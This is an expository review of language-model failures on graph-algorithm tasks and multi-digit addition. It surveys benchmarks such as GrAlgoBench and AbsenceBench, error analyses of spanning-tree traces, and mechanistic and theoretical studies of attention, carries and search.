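The edge count can even cause an error if the model uses it to decide when to stop. The model counts an edge that closes a cycle as one of the seven, so it stops before it reaches E-G and leaves G out. Checking that the seven edges connect all eight nodes would reveal the error.

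The trees with a total of 29 also pass that check, because they are spanning trees. To show that one of them is not minimal, a checker can add a rejected edge and look for a heavier edge in the cycle it forms. Adding B-D to the tree that contains C-E forms the cycle B-C-E-D, and replacing C-E with the lighter B-D gives a lighter tree. The checker needs the list of chosen edges to do this, but many benchmarks ask only for the total.

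### GrAlgoBench and the scores with and without code

The largest set of results on this task comes from GrAlgoBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It has 2,700 graphs, 50 for each of nine tasks at each of six sizes, from 8–15 nodes to 121–160. Three tasks call for exhaustive checking: finding the highest number of neighbours any node has, the heaviest triangle, and the largest group of nodes that are all neighbours of one another. Three call for search: counting the heavy paths in a tree, counting the nodes within a given distance, and finding the longest shortest path. The other three call for a greedy approach: finding the minimum spanning tree, the largest subgraph in which every node keeps at least a given number of neighbours, and the node that can reach the fewest others within a distance limit.

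Spanning-tree problems became difficult well before the graphs reached their largest size. With 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen3-32B found the correct total in at least one of eight attempts on 63% of the problems, and its majority answer was right on 30%. With 51 to 80 nodes, the figures were 48% and 14%. The gap suggests that the model could often solve a problem but made mistakes in most of its attempts.

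The experiment with code described earlier also covered graphs with 81 to 120 nodes. These are the shares of spanning-tree problems that each model solved in at least one attempt at the two sizes:

| Model (2025) | 81–120 nodes, prose | 81–120 nodes, code | 121–160 nodes, prose | 121–160 nodes, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 97% | 0% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 99% | 0% | 92% |
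| GPT-5 mini | 3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The comparison puts prose at some disadvantage because each answer was limited to 32,768 tokens. The graphs in the largest group had about 400 edges on average across the nine tasks. A short program fits easily within the limit, but a careful run of Kruskal's algorithm with repeated self-checks may not, so some of the zeros could come from traces that reached the limit before finishing.

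Longer inputs also lowered accuracy when the graph stayed the same size. On graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges, Zhang and colleagues lengthened only the node names. As the average input grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, R1's success rate at finding the heaviest triangle fell from 100% to 22%. They did not run this test on spanning trees.

### What the error labels show

In labeling wrong answers, o3-mini sorted execution errors into three kinds: updating a stored result wrongly, leaving out a necessary element, and misjudging a condition. For a spanning tree, these roughly correspond to a failed merge, an overlooked edge, and a wrong judgment about whether an edge creates a cycle.

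The shares given earlier for Qwen3-32B, 48.6% for execution errors and 5.7% for wrong choices of algorithm, combine all three greedy tasks, so the shares for spanning trees alone could differ. Errors in remembering the graph made up more than 21%, as they did on the search tasks.

A trace that Zhang and colleagues print in condensed form shows how slips accumulate and how hard they are to label. Qwen3-32B had to find the minimum spanning tree of a graph with 50 Sydney streets as nodes and 63 edges. It used Kruskal's algorithm and answered 217, but running the algorithm on the printed list gives 220. The table compares the correct tree with the model's final tally. The tally's numbers for weights 7, 9 and 10 are derived from the subtotals the model wrote down.

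| Weight | Edges in the correct tree | Edges in the model's tally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 49 | 49 |

Both columns add up to 49, the right number of edges for 50 nodes, because four missing edges and four extra ones cancel out. Checking the number of edges would therefore not have caught these errors. The model also entered the eight edges of weight 1 as 6 in its final sum, which made the total two lower than it should have been based on the model's own tally.

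The nine edges of weight 6 are most likely the six correct ones and three others. One of these leads to Warrigal Drive and really has a weight of 7. Another joins Pittwater Road to Quarter Sessions Road and closes a cycle through Eastview Road. The third joins Quarter Sessions Road to Timbarra Road and replaces an edge of weight 4 that the model had overlooked, as C-E replaces B-D in the small example.

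The printed labels miss some of these errors. The first label marks an omission among the edges of weight 4, but the model had already counted six edges of weight 3 instead of seven and totalled the weights of the first thirteen edges as 16 instead of 18. Another label marks the rejection of the edge between Old Glenfield Road and Quarter Sessions Road as a mistake, but the rejection was correct because two lighter edges already connect those streets through Brushtail Court. One trace can't show how common such mislabelling is, but it is a reason to treat the 48.6% as a rough figure. The large gap between execution errors and wrong choices of algorithm is better supported, because the experiment with code also suggests it.

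### Self-checks that miss the error

Qwen3-32B repeatedly checked its work in the Sydney trace. It found that it had missed the edge to Fairy Dell Close, then found three more missing edges of weight 6 and restarted the calculation. But it never recovered the missing edge of weight 3, and it repeated several of its earlier miscounts after restarting.

This fits the low success rate of self-checks described earlier, usually under 30%, although that figure is somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe an effective check as one that correctly identifies an earlier error, but they asked the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only whether the segment effectively evaluates or verifies what came before. The judge may therefore have counted as effective some checks that correctly found no error.

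Most of the ineffective checks repeated earlier steps or added irrelevant material. Little of the extra length came after the models had found the right answer. On the graph tasks, when a response contained the correct answer, that answer first appeared, on average, at least 88% of the way through the text.

### Finer categories in AlgBench and MAGMA

*AlgBench*, a benchmark of more than 3,000 problems on 27 algorithms, has more specific labels for execution errors. Those that apply to spanning trees include sorting edges wrongly, missing a cycle, building the graph wrongly, mismanaging a priority queue (such as Prim's list of candidates), stopping at the wrong time and making an arithmetic mistake. The cycle label covers only edges that a model accepted but should have rejected. Wrongly rejecting B-D has no label of its own, although that mistake is harder to notice.

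Experienced competitive programmers wrote the problems, 120 of which concern minimum spanning trees. The prompts named the algorithm to use and ruled out running code, so choosing the wrong method should explain few of the failures. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Grok 4 did best, each solving 69% of the spanning-tree problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They were followed by o3 with 64% and Gemini 3 Pro with 61%. All four models date from 2025. The nine leading models all did better at finding shortest paths from a single node, which also requires repeatedly choosing the best candidate from a changing list. But the two sets contain different problems, so this doesn't show that spanning trees are inherently harder.

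MAGMA, an earlier benchmark introduced in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024), scored each step separately. It gave models a graph and the correct result of every earlier step of Prim's algorithm, then asked for the next list of tree edges. Small models trained on such problems for the study did better than GPT-4o. Because each question began from a correct state, the scores measure errors in single steps but not how an error affects later steps.

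Taylor and colleagues counted missing and extra nodes or edges as separate errors. Models trained only on final answers often gave extra edges on Prim's algorithm, probably because they wrote down the finished tree when the question asked for an intermediate one. The count of "hallucinations" can therefore include real edges that the model listed too early.

### Input formats and newer tests

The format of the graph may also affect how often a model makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that performance was largely independent of format, but their spanning-tree results don't fit that conclusion well. On graphs with 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen3-32B solved 23% of the problems from an edge list and 53% from a table or from an edge list with numbered nodes. The 23% is also far below the 63% that the same model scored on this task and graph size in their main results, so these scores are not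 very stable.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, compared prompt formats for graphs on 24 kinds of problem, including minimum spanning trees with 14 to 20 nodes. QwQ-32B averaged 71% when the prompt listed each node's neighbours and 62% when it gave the graph as a matrix. For o3-mini and R1, scores in the best and worst formats differed by less than three points. R1 scored 96% on the study's easy set, which includes spanning trees on sparse graphs, and 64% on its hard set, which includes those on dense graphs. The hard set also contains more difficult kinds of problem, but density alone adds work, because a graph with 20 nodes can have up to 190 edges and a spanning tree uses only 19 of them.

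The high shares of execution errors in *GTBench* come from a group of only 21 questions on topics including Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms, and GPT-5 failed nine of them.

For models from later in 2026, the closest evidence concerns reachability, or whether a path joins two nodes, which is what Kruskal's algorithm checks to avoid creating a cycle. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low reasoning effort, answered 98% of yes-or-no reachability questions correctly. On multiple-choice questions its overall accuracy was 50%, falling from 79% to 25% as the graph's connected components grew. A model working through Kruskal's algorithm must check reachability for every edge it considers, and the components grow as it adds edges.

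## How models add, and why their sums slip

The weight of a spanning tree is a sum, so a model can choose every edge correctly and still report a wrong total. The school method of addition works from right to left, one column at a time, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. If it answers directly, it has to write the first digit before any of the digits that the first one depends on.

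### A sum whose first digit depends on its last

In 3478 + 2525 = 6003, a carry runs through the whole sum:

| Column | Digits | Carry from the right | Column sum | Digit in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

In 3478 + 2525 = 6003, the carry starts in the ones column and passes through two columns whose own digits add up to 9. If the first number were 3474, nothing would carry and the answer would be 5999. Whether the first digit is 5 or 6 therefore depends on the ones digits, and a model that answers directly has to get it right without writing out the carries. If it writes 5 and gets the other digits right, its answer is 5003, which is 1000 too low.

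How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it adds. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes two common schemes. Google's Gemma 3 uses one token per digit. GPT-5 cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 3478 becomes 347 and 8, and the model has to resolve the entire carry chain before writing the first token of the answer.

### Rough sizes and last digits

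A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons then transform it. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called activations. A transformer has no built-in adder, so the model has to learn to add during training.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how four open-weight models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the models to answer these problems correctly.

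Most of those neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to different features of the numbers, and 158 became the most likely answer because several neurons raised its likelihood at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They studied only problems that the models solved correctly, with numbers small enough to fit in one token, so their results explain errors only indirectly.

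Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

This arrangement would produce near misses. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too low. Even a very close estimate can give the wrong first digit. For example, 3478 + 2525 is 6003, so an estimate that is 4 too low starts with 5 instead of 6.

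*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni, 2025) describes how models may represent numbers. Each number corresponds to a point on a helix, which combines a straight component that grows with the number and circular components that repeat at fixed intervals. The model adds two numbers by combining their positions, much like adding angles on a clock face. On a circle with ten digits, each digit takes up 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 468 degrees, or 108 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3. That is the correct last digit of 8 + 5, but the position doesn't record the full turn, which is the carry.

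The carry therefore has to come from somewhere else, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It altered a model's activations for one digit of a sum so that a carry should result, then checked whether the next digit changed too. The circuits for different digit positions worked largely independently, which suggests that a separate mechanism handles carries.

### Looking one digit ahead

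Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models estimate a carry by looking only at the next column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to *t*, the carry from it is one of two values:

$$c \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

The two are the same unless *t* is 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones digits, which are out of view, and the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

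To test this, Baeumel and colleagues gave two small models that write one digit per token, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, 100 sums of each of five kinds. These are the shares in which the first digit was right:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
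| Tens add up to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts, but guessing would be right only half the time, so the models must have had some information about the ones digits. Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the heuristic should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to what both models achieved. That calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two random digits and comes up one time in ten. Guessing in those cases would therefore give about 95% overall. Gemma's 97% to 98% is higher than that and fits the table's success rate of about four in five on the difficult sums.

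With larger tokens, the same problem appears in longer sums. Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, got almost all of the sums above right. On six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens, its accuracy fell sharply when a carry began two digits beyond the end of the first token.

Transformers can learn to add more accurately. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports on 46 small networks trained only on sums and differences of 5 to 15 digits. Early versions failed on long chains of carries, so the researchers added more of these to the training data. Many of the resulting networks were more than 99.999% accurate. They worked from left to right with an exact method, finding each column's carry and then combining the carries across columns. At these lengths, general language models' errors therefore come from what they learned, not from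 a limit of the architecture.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested much stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked for only the sum. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. Most models already made some errors at 20 digits.

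Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63% of GPT-5's. In a close carry error, a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10, and the model carries when it shouldn't or fails to carry when it should. For example, it might answer 5003 instead of 6003 for 3478 + 2525. A misalignment error is consistent with shifting one number by one or more places, as if the model had added 3478 and 25250. Most of Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

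Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. Opus 4.1, which appears to use similar tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models usually shifted it by one. But the models that use single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so using such tokens doesn't solve the problem.

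Close carry errors looked more like independent random errors. If each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15, and a 1% failure rate at each would leave 86% of such sums correct. On problems with exactly 15 close carries, the position of the first error roughly matched what independent failures at a constant rate would produce, although several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

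*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a more general explanation, attributing errors in arithmetic and similar tasks to imprecise attention when the text contains many similar tokens. This would fit digit misalignment well, since in a long number the model has to pick out one digit among dozens that look alike. A formula based on this idea matched the measured error rates in several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm.

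### What changes when the model writes the sum out

The tests above mostly concern sums that a model answers directly. In a chain of thought, the model can write that 8 + 5 is 13, note the carry, and move on to the tens. Each carry is then in the text before the model needs it, and no step is harder than adding two digits and a 1.

Writing out a running total helps even more with long lists. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Gemma-7B, without any worked steps, got 96.5% of two-number sums right, but only 38% with four numbers and 2% with six. With more numbers in a column, the carry can take more values, and looking at one column is less often enough to determine it. Adding six numbers one at a time takes five additions. If the model got each addition right 96.5% of the time, the final total would be right about 84% of the time. This estimate is rough because the running total soon has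 more than three digits.

The benefit depends on the model calculating as it writes, not just justifying an answer it already has. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied this with problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, were used to predict the values of A and B at every token. Before the chain of thought began, the best probe for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B predicted B correctly in about 50% of cases and A in 18%. During the chain, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. The other eight models showed the same pattern. Changing activations within the chain could change the final answer, but changing those from the question could not.

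In an earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think* (2024), Kudo and colleagues had concluded instead that models solve single-step parts in advance, because the probes predicted B with 99.7% accuracy before the chain began. For the later version, they made sure that no expression, such as 2 + 3, appeared in both the training and the test data. The earlier probes had probably learned some of the sums themselves, so their accuracy did not show that the model had already added the numbers.

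Both versions cover short, simple chains that the models almost always got right. Kudo and colleagues examined a few wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B and found that a probe could often read the correct value at an earlier point in the chain. They don't know why the model then wrote a wrong one.

### Slips that remain in a written sum

A written calculation has its own weak points, because the model must repeatedly copy numbers from earlier in the text. In the eight-node spanning tree, the running total goes from 13 to 20 when the model adds D-F (7), and from 20 to 28 when it adds E-G (8). It can go wrong at the end in several ways:

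| Slip | What the model writes | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weight of E-G as 3 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 23 |
| Drops D-F from the sum | 13 + 8 = 21 | 21 |
| Adds D-F, then goes back to the old total | 13 + 7 = 20, 13 + 8 = 21 | 21 |
| Adds wrongly | 20 + 8 = 38 | 38 |

Only the last row contains a false equation. In the other three, the arithmetic is correct but uses the wrong numbers, so recomputing each equation would not reveal the error. Dropping a term and reusing a stale total lead to the same answer, and only the trace shows which happened.

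Even with a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some wrong sums, either because it did not use the tool or because it miscopied the program's result. In the Sydney trace, Qwen3-32B similarly miscopied one of its own counts into the final sum.

Arithmetic accounts for a limited share of models' errors on ordinary mathematics problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 61 wrong numerical calculations and 31 miscounts, compared with 230 errors of logic and 185 of understanding the problem. Some problems fall into more than one category. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a reasoning model reaches the right answer, continues, and ends with a wrong one. Calculation errors were not the main cause for any model on any benchmark, and often made up less than 10% of the cases. But many of those problems involve diagrams, which create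 other ways to fail. Arithmetic's share would likely be higher in a task that consists of hundreds of small additions.

### Probing for the right sum behind a wrong answer

When a model writes a wrong sum, its activations may still contain information about the right one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) looked for this information in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without reasoning training. The model had to add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1000.

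The model got 3,329 of 319,972 such sums wrong, about 1%. All but one of these wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, while only 16% had a wrong ones digit, so Sun and colleagues trained their probes to predict the hundreds digit alone. They selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. The probes received the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer.

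One probe used the idea of numbers on a circle. From the activations *x*, it calculates an angle with two learned sets of weights, and converts the angle to a digit:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1^\top x,\ w_2^\top x), \qquad \hat{y} = \theta \cdot \frac{10}{2\pi}$$

This probe and two more flexible ones, a logistic classifier and a small neural network, predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. When Sun and colleagues trained them to predict the digit of the true sum instead, they were also more than 90% accurate. A probe that just predicted the model's own answer would have been right about half the time, because half of those answers were wrong. A linear probe, which looks for digits arranged along a straight line, failed at both tasks.

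Sun and colleagues then built two main kinds of error detector. One kind compared a probe for the model's answer with a probe for the true sum and reported an error when the two disagreed. The other was trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most detectors were over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits, and for Microsoft's Phi-3.

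The next test used word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Sun and colleagues kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation in a fixed format. In one problem, the model had to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. It answered 2745, which is exactly 100 too high. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as good as detectors trained on the word problems. The best detector was 72% accurate when the model could write its steps freely, which is closer to the trace of a reasoning model.

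### Whether the model "knows" the right sum

A probe for the true sum might do the addition itself, as the early probes in the study by Kudo and colleagues probably did. Sun and colleagues checked for this by training probes to read the digits of the two original numbers at layer 5 of 26. Those probes were 88% to 100% accurate, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers. If the sum probes were doing the addition, they should have worked at layer 5 too. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that they weren't, because the digits at layer 5 could be in a form that a small probe can read but not easily add.

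The split between training and test data also leaves some doubt, because sums below 1000 have only 36 possible pairs of hundreds digits, and nearly all of them would appear in both sets. Knowing the pair leaves two possibilities for the answer's hundreds digit, and the carry decides between them. The model's errors are probably mostly on sums where the carry is hard to determine, while most sums it gets right are easy. An error detector could therefore do well partly by recognising hard sums. Comparing wrong answers with right answers to equally hard sums would show how much this matters.

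Sun and colleagues think the activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe learns to refine and the model fails to use fully. This differs from working out the right sum and then writing a different one. For 3478 + 2525, for example, the activations might indicate that the sum is very close to 6000 but not whether it is above or below.

The results of trying to correct errors fit this interpretation. Whenever a detector flagged a step in a word problem, Sun and colleagues added a short message, such as a remark that the step looked suspicious, and had the model redo the equation. The detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of these were wrong. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178. With a message to work through the sum step by step, it corrected only 11. The 22 steps flagged by mistake stayed correct with every message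 except the most strongly worded one, which led the model to get one wrong. If the model could easily produce the right sum, a second try should have fixed more than 12% of the errors.

These figures come from data in which about half the answers were wrong. At the model's normal error rate of about 1%, most alarms would be false. If a detector caught 95% of wrong answers and flagged 5% of right ones, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

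## Why a model misses edges in a list it can read

When DeepSeek-R1 left out an edge in the path-finding problems, the model only had to copy that edge from the prompt, not calculate it like a sum. Most explanations of this failure start from attention, the part of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier in the text. Attention works well for finding a matching entry, but a search also requires establishing that no other entry matches, which is much harder.

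### Attention as a lookup

When a model is about to write a token, each attention head produces a query, a list of numbers that encodes what information to retrieve. Every earlier token has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The head turns the comparisons into weights and returns the weighted average of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formulas are:

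$$w_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j$$

Suppose the model needs an edge at D in the eight-node graph, and each of the nine entries is one token. B-D, D-E and D-F match the query. If each match scores 5 and every other entry scores 0, the three matches get about 99% of the weight. In a list of 400 edges with the same scores, they get only about 53%, because the small weights of the other 397 entries add up. A model can compensate by giving matches higher scores, but this also magnifies any small differences between them, so one match may get most of the weight, leaving little for the other two.

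A real entry takes up several tokens, and the token for F doesn't by itself show that D comes before it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes a two-layer transformer that can handle this in a directed graph. The first layer copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node, so that the second layer can match the current node and retrieve a neighbour. The paper proves that a single layer can't do this efficiently, because on dense graphs its size (heads times width times precision) has to grow with the square of the number of nodes, even if only one edge leaves the node being looked up. With two layers, nearly linear growth is enough for a full depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try another. Large language models have dozens of layers, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from fetching an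 edge.

### Why a complete list is harder than one edge

To state that D has E as a neighbour, the model needs to find only the entry D-E. To state that it has found all of D's neighbours, it also has to rule out every other entry. The same difference applies to other statements in a search:

| Statement | What would make it true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| D-E is an edge | the entry D-E | no such entry in the list |
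| D's only neighbours are B and E | no other entry with D in it | the entry D-F |
| F is a new node | no earlier level with F in it | one earlier level with F in it |
| Level 4 is empty | no edge from level 3 to a new node | the entry F-H |

Except for the statement about D-E, these are all claims that something is absent. To support them, the model has to check every place where a counterexample could be, and in a long shuffled list the matches may be far apart. The model can also end the sentence after B and E, and the list will look complete even if it missed a match.

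Forgotten edges, false claims of completeness and levels mistakenly reported as empty can all result from the model failing to retrieve a single match. A claim that the next level is empty depends on the edges of every node in the current level.

An invented edge is easier to check, because there is only one pair to look for. But attention weights always add up to 1, so a query for E-H returns something even when E-H isn't in the list, perhaps a mixture of E-G and F-H. This could be one source of invented edges, unless the model has learned to put the weight on a neutral token when nothing matches. Heyman and Zylberberg studied only the models' text, so their results can't confirm this.

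### Evidence from missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models notice omissions. The researchers gave each model a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy missing about 10% of its elements, and asked what was gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71%. R1 scored 30%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

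Fu and colleagues suggest that a gap provides no key for attention to match. As evidence, they report that scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing. But placeholders also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help whatever the cause of the errors. The experiments show that models find omissions harder to detect than insertions, but the explanation about keys remains an inference.

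Fox, Markham and colleagues still found this difference in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They removed, added or altered facts in clinical notes and had language models compare the notes with a transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models scored the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when facts were added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when facts were removed. Guessing would give 50%. Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so omissions are not harder for every reader.

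Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, while rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts first lets the model search for specific items instead of judging whether anything is missing. The more sensitive of two such methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

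For a graph, the equivalent is to write down for each entry in the list whether it contains D. A prompt in *SLIDERS* (2026), a system for extracting evidence from documents, requires this kind of record. The model must write "match" or "no match" for every entry, and the prompt includes "Checked entries [1]-[50]" in an example of a wrong answer. A model could write that summary without checking every entry, but a skipped entry is visible when each one needs a written verdict.

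Writing out every check takes too much text for a large graph. Checking nine entries for each of eight nodes takes 72 verdicts. A graph with 140 nodes and 400 edges, typical of the largest group in GrAlgoBench, would take 56,000, more than Zhang and colleagues' token limit for an entire answer. Building adjacency lists first wouldn't avoid the problem, because a model can only add text at the end, so it must find all of D's edges before it can write D's complete list in one place. In practice, a model working in prose has to leave most of the checking to attention, with no written record.

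### Keeping track of visited nodes

Breadth-first search requires a second kind of lookup to decide which of D's neighbours are new. Finding B in level 1 shows that B is old, but the model has to check every level so far to show that F is new. The visited set also changes each time the model finds a new node, while the edge list stays the same.

A graph with *N* nodes has $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes, which is 256 for eight nodes and about $10^{42}$ for 140. Exact depth-first search has to distinguish these sets, and Ma and Sojoudi use this to show that the model's internal representation must grow roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

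The model can more easily tell which nodes it has visited if its trace regularly restates the visited set. Otherwise it has to reconstruct the set from sentences written at different points, which also mention nodes the search has not reached. For example, if the model reads out the edge D-F while looking for something else, F appears in the trace before the search has visited it. That could lead the model to reject F as already visited, the mistake described earlier, although the studies of traces have not tested this explanation.

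### Small transformers trained to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked whether such failures come from too little data, too small a model or the transformer itself. They trained small transformers from scratch on newly generated directed graphs without cycles. The model received a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and had to give the next node on a path from the start to the goal. With the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, a start of 8 and a goal of 6, the answer is 3.

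Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. A model trained on simple random graphs was 93% accurate at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% accurate at 5, because such graphs rarely require a long lookahead. A model trained on graphs with evenly distributed lookaheads, designed to make shortcuts useless, was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead up to 20.

To find out how the successful models worked, the researchers altered parts of the input and individual attention weights and traced the effects through the network. For each node, the models kept a record of the other nodes it could reach, and they merged these records from layer to layer. In the eight-node graph, A's record would start with B and C. One merge would add D and E, and a second, using D's record, would add F, G and H. The distance a record covers can double with each layer. This mechanism accounted for at least 92% of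 the examples at every lookahead tested, compared with 5% or less in an untrained network, which is good evidence that these models used it. But it operates within a single prediction, and reasoning models may not use it when they write out a search.

With a fixed model size, training runs succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and very rarely as the maximum graph size approached 50 nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters did not consistently reduce the training it needed. Splitting the task into the steps of a depth-first search made it easier to learn, but the models still had trouble with larger graphs, and larger models used more computation to learn the task.

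Saparov and colleagues suggest in their abstract that greater scale will not produce robust search, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that much larger models might succeed. The view in their conclusion fits the evidence better, because Qwen3-32B has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest model they trained.

### Whether the failure is fundamental

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that some of these failures come from the training setup. The paper studies the path-star task, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a start node and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the arm's first node requires a search, since each later node follows from the one before it by a single edge.

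In standard training, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier ones, so it can learn to get every node except the first right by looking up the next edge. It then has only one token per example from which to learn to find the correct arm, and that isn't enough. Even on graphs with nine nodes, models trained this way did no better than guessing.

Several small changes made the task learnable, including hiding some of the earlier nodes, training the model to predict several nodes ahead, and mixing arms of different lengths. Frydenlund explains that each change breaks the search into smaller problems the model can learn from. This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues had more success, since their training graphs varied in shape and path length.

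Other experiments suggest that the hard part is following edges through a shuffled list. In one, the model had to write each arm's first and last nodes as a pair before answering. It often identified the right nodes but paired them incorrectly, although pairing them requires no choice between arms. The order of the edges also mattered. These models process each token using only earlier tokens, so they can't use a later edge when processing an earlier one. When each arm's edges appeared in path order, even with other arms' edges in between, the task became learnable. This agrees with the near-perfect results on ordered chains in DeepRD. The restriction to earlier tokens may also help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview gained more from its earlier traces when they came before the edge list, since it could then use them when processing the list.

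The path-star results show that a model's failure to learn a small search task doesn't prove that next-token training has a basic flaw. But the fixes all stopped working as the graphs grew, so they don't solve the problem of scale.

More recent theory also points to the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which nodes are connected if no shortest path is longer than $3^L$ edges. The model learns the exact algorithm from training graphs within this limit, but larger path lengths encourage a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. In experiments, keeping the training graphs within the limit also led standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm.

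Ma and Sojoudi proved that two-layer transformers can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs, given carefully chosen training traces and an idealised form of training. The result doesn't show that ordinary language-model training teaches transformers to search reliably.

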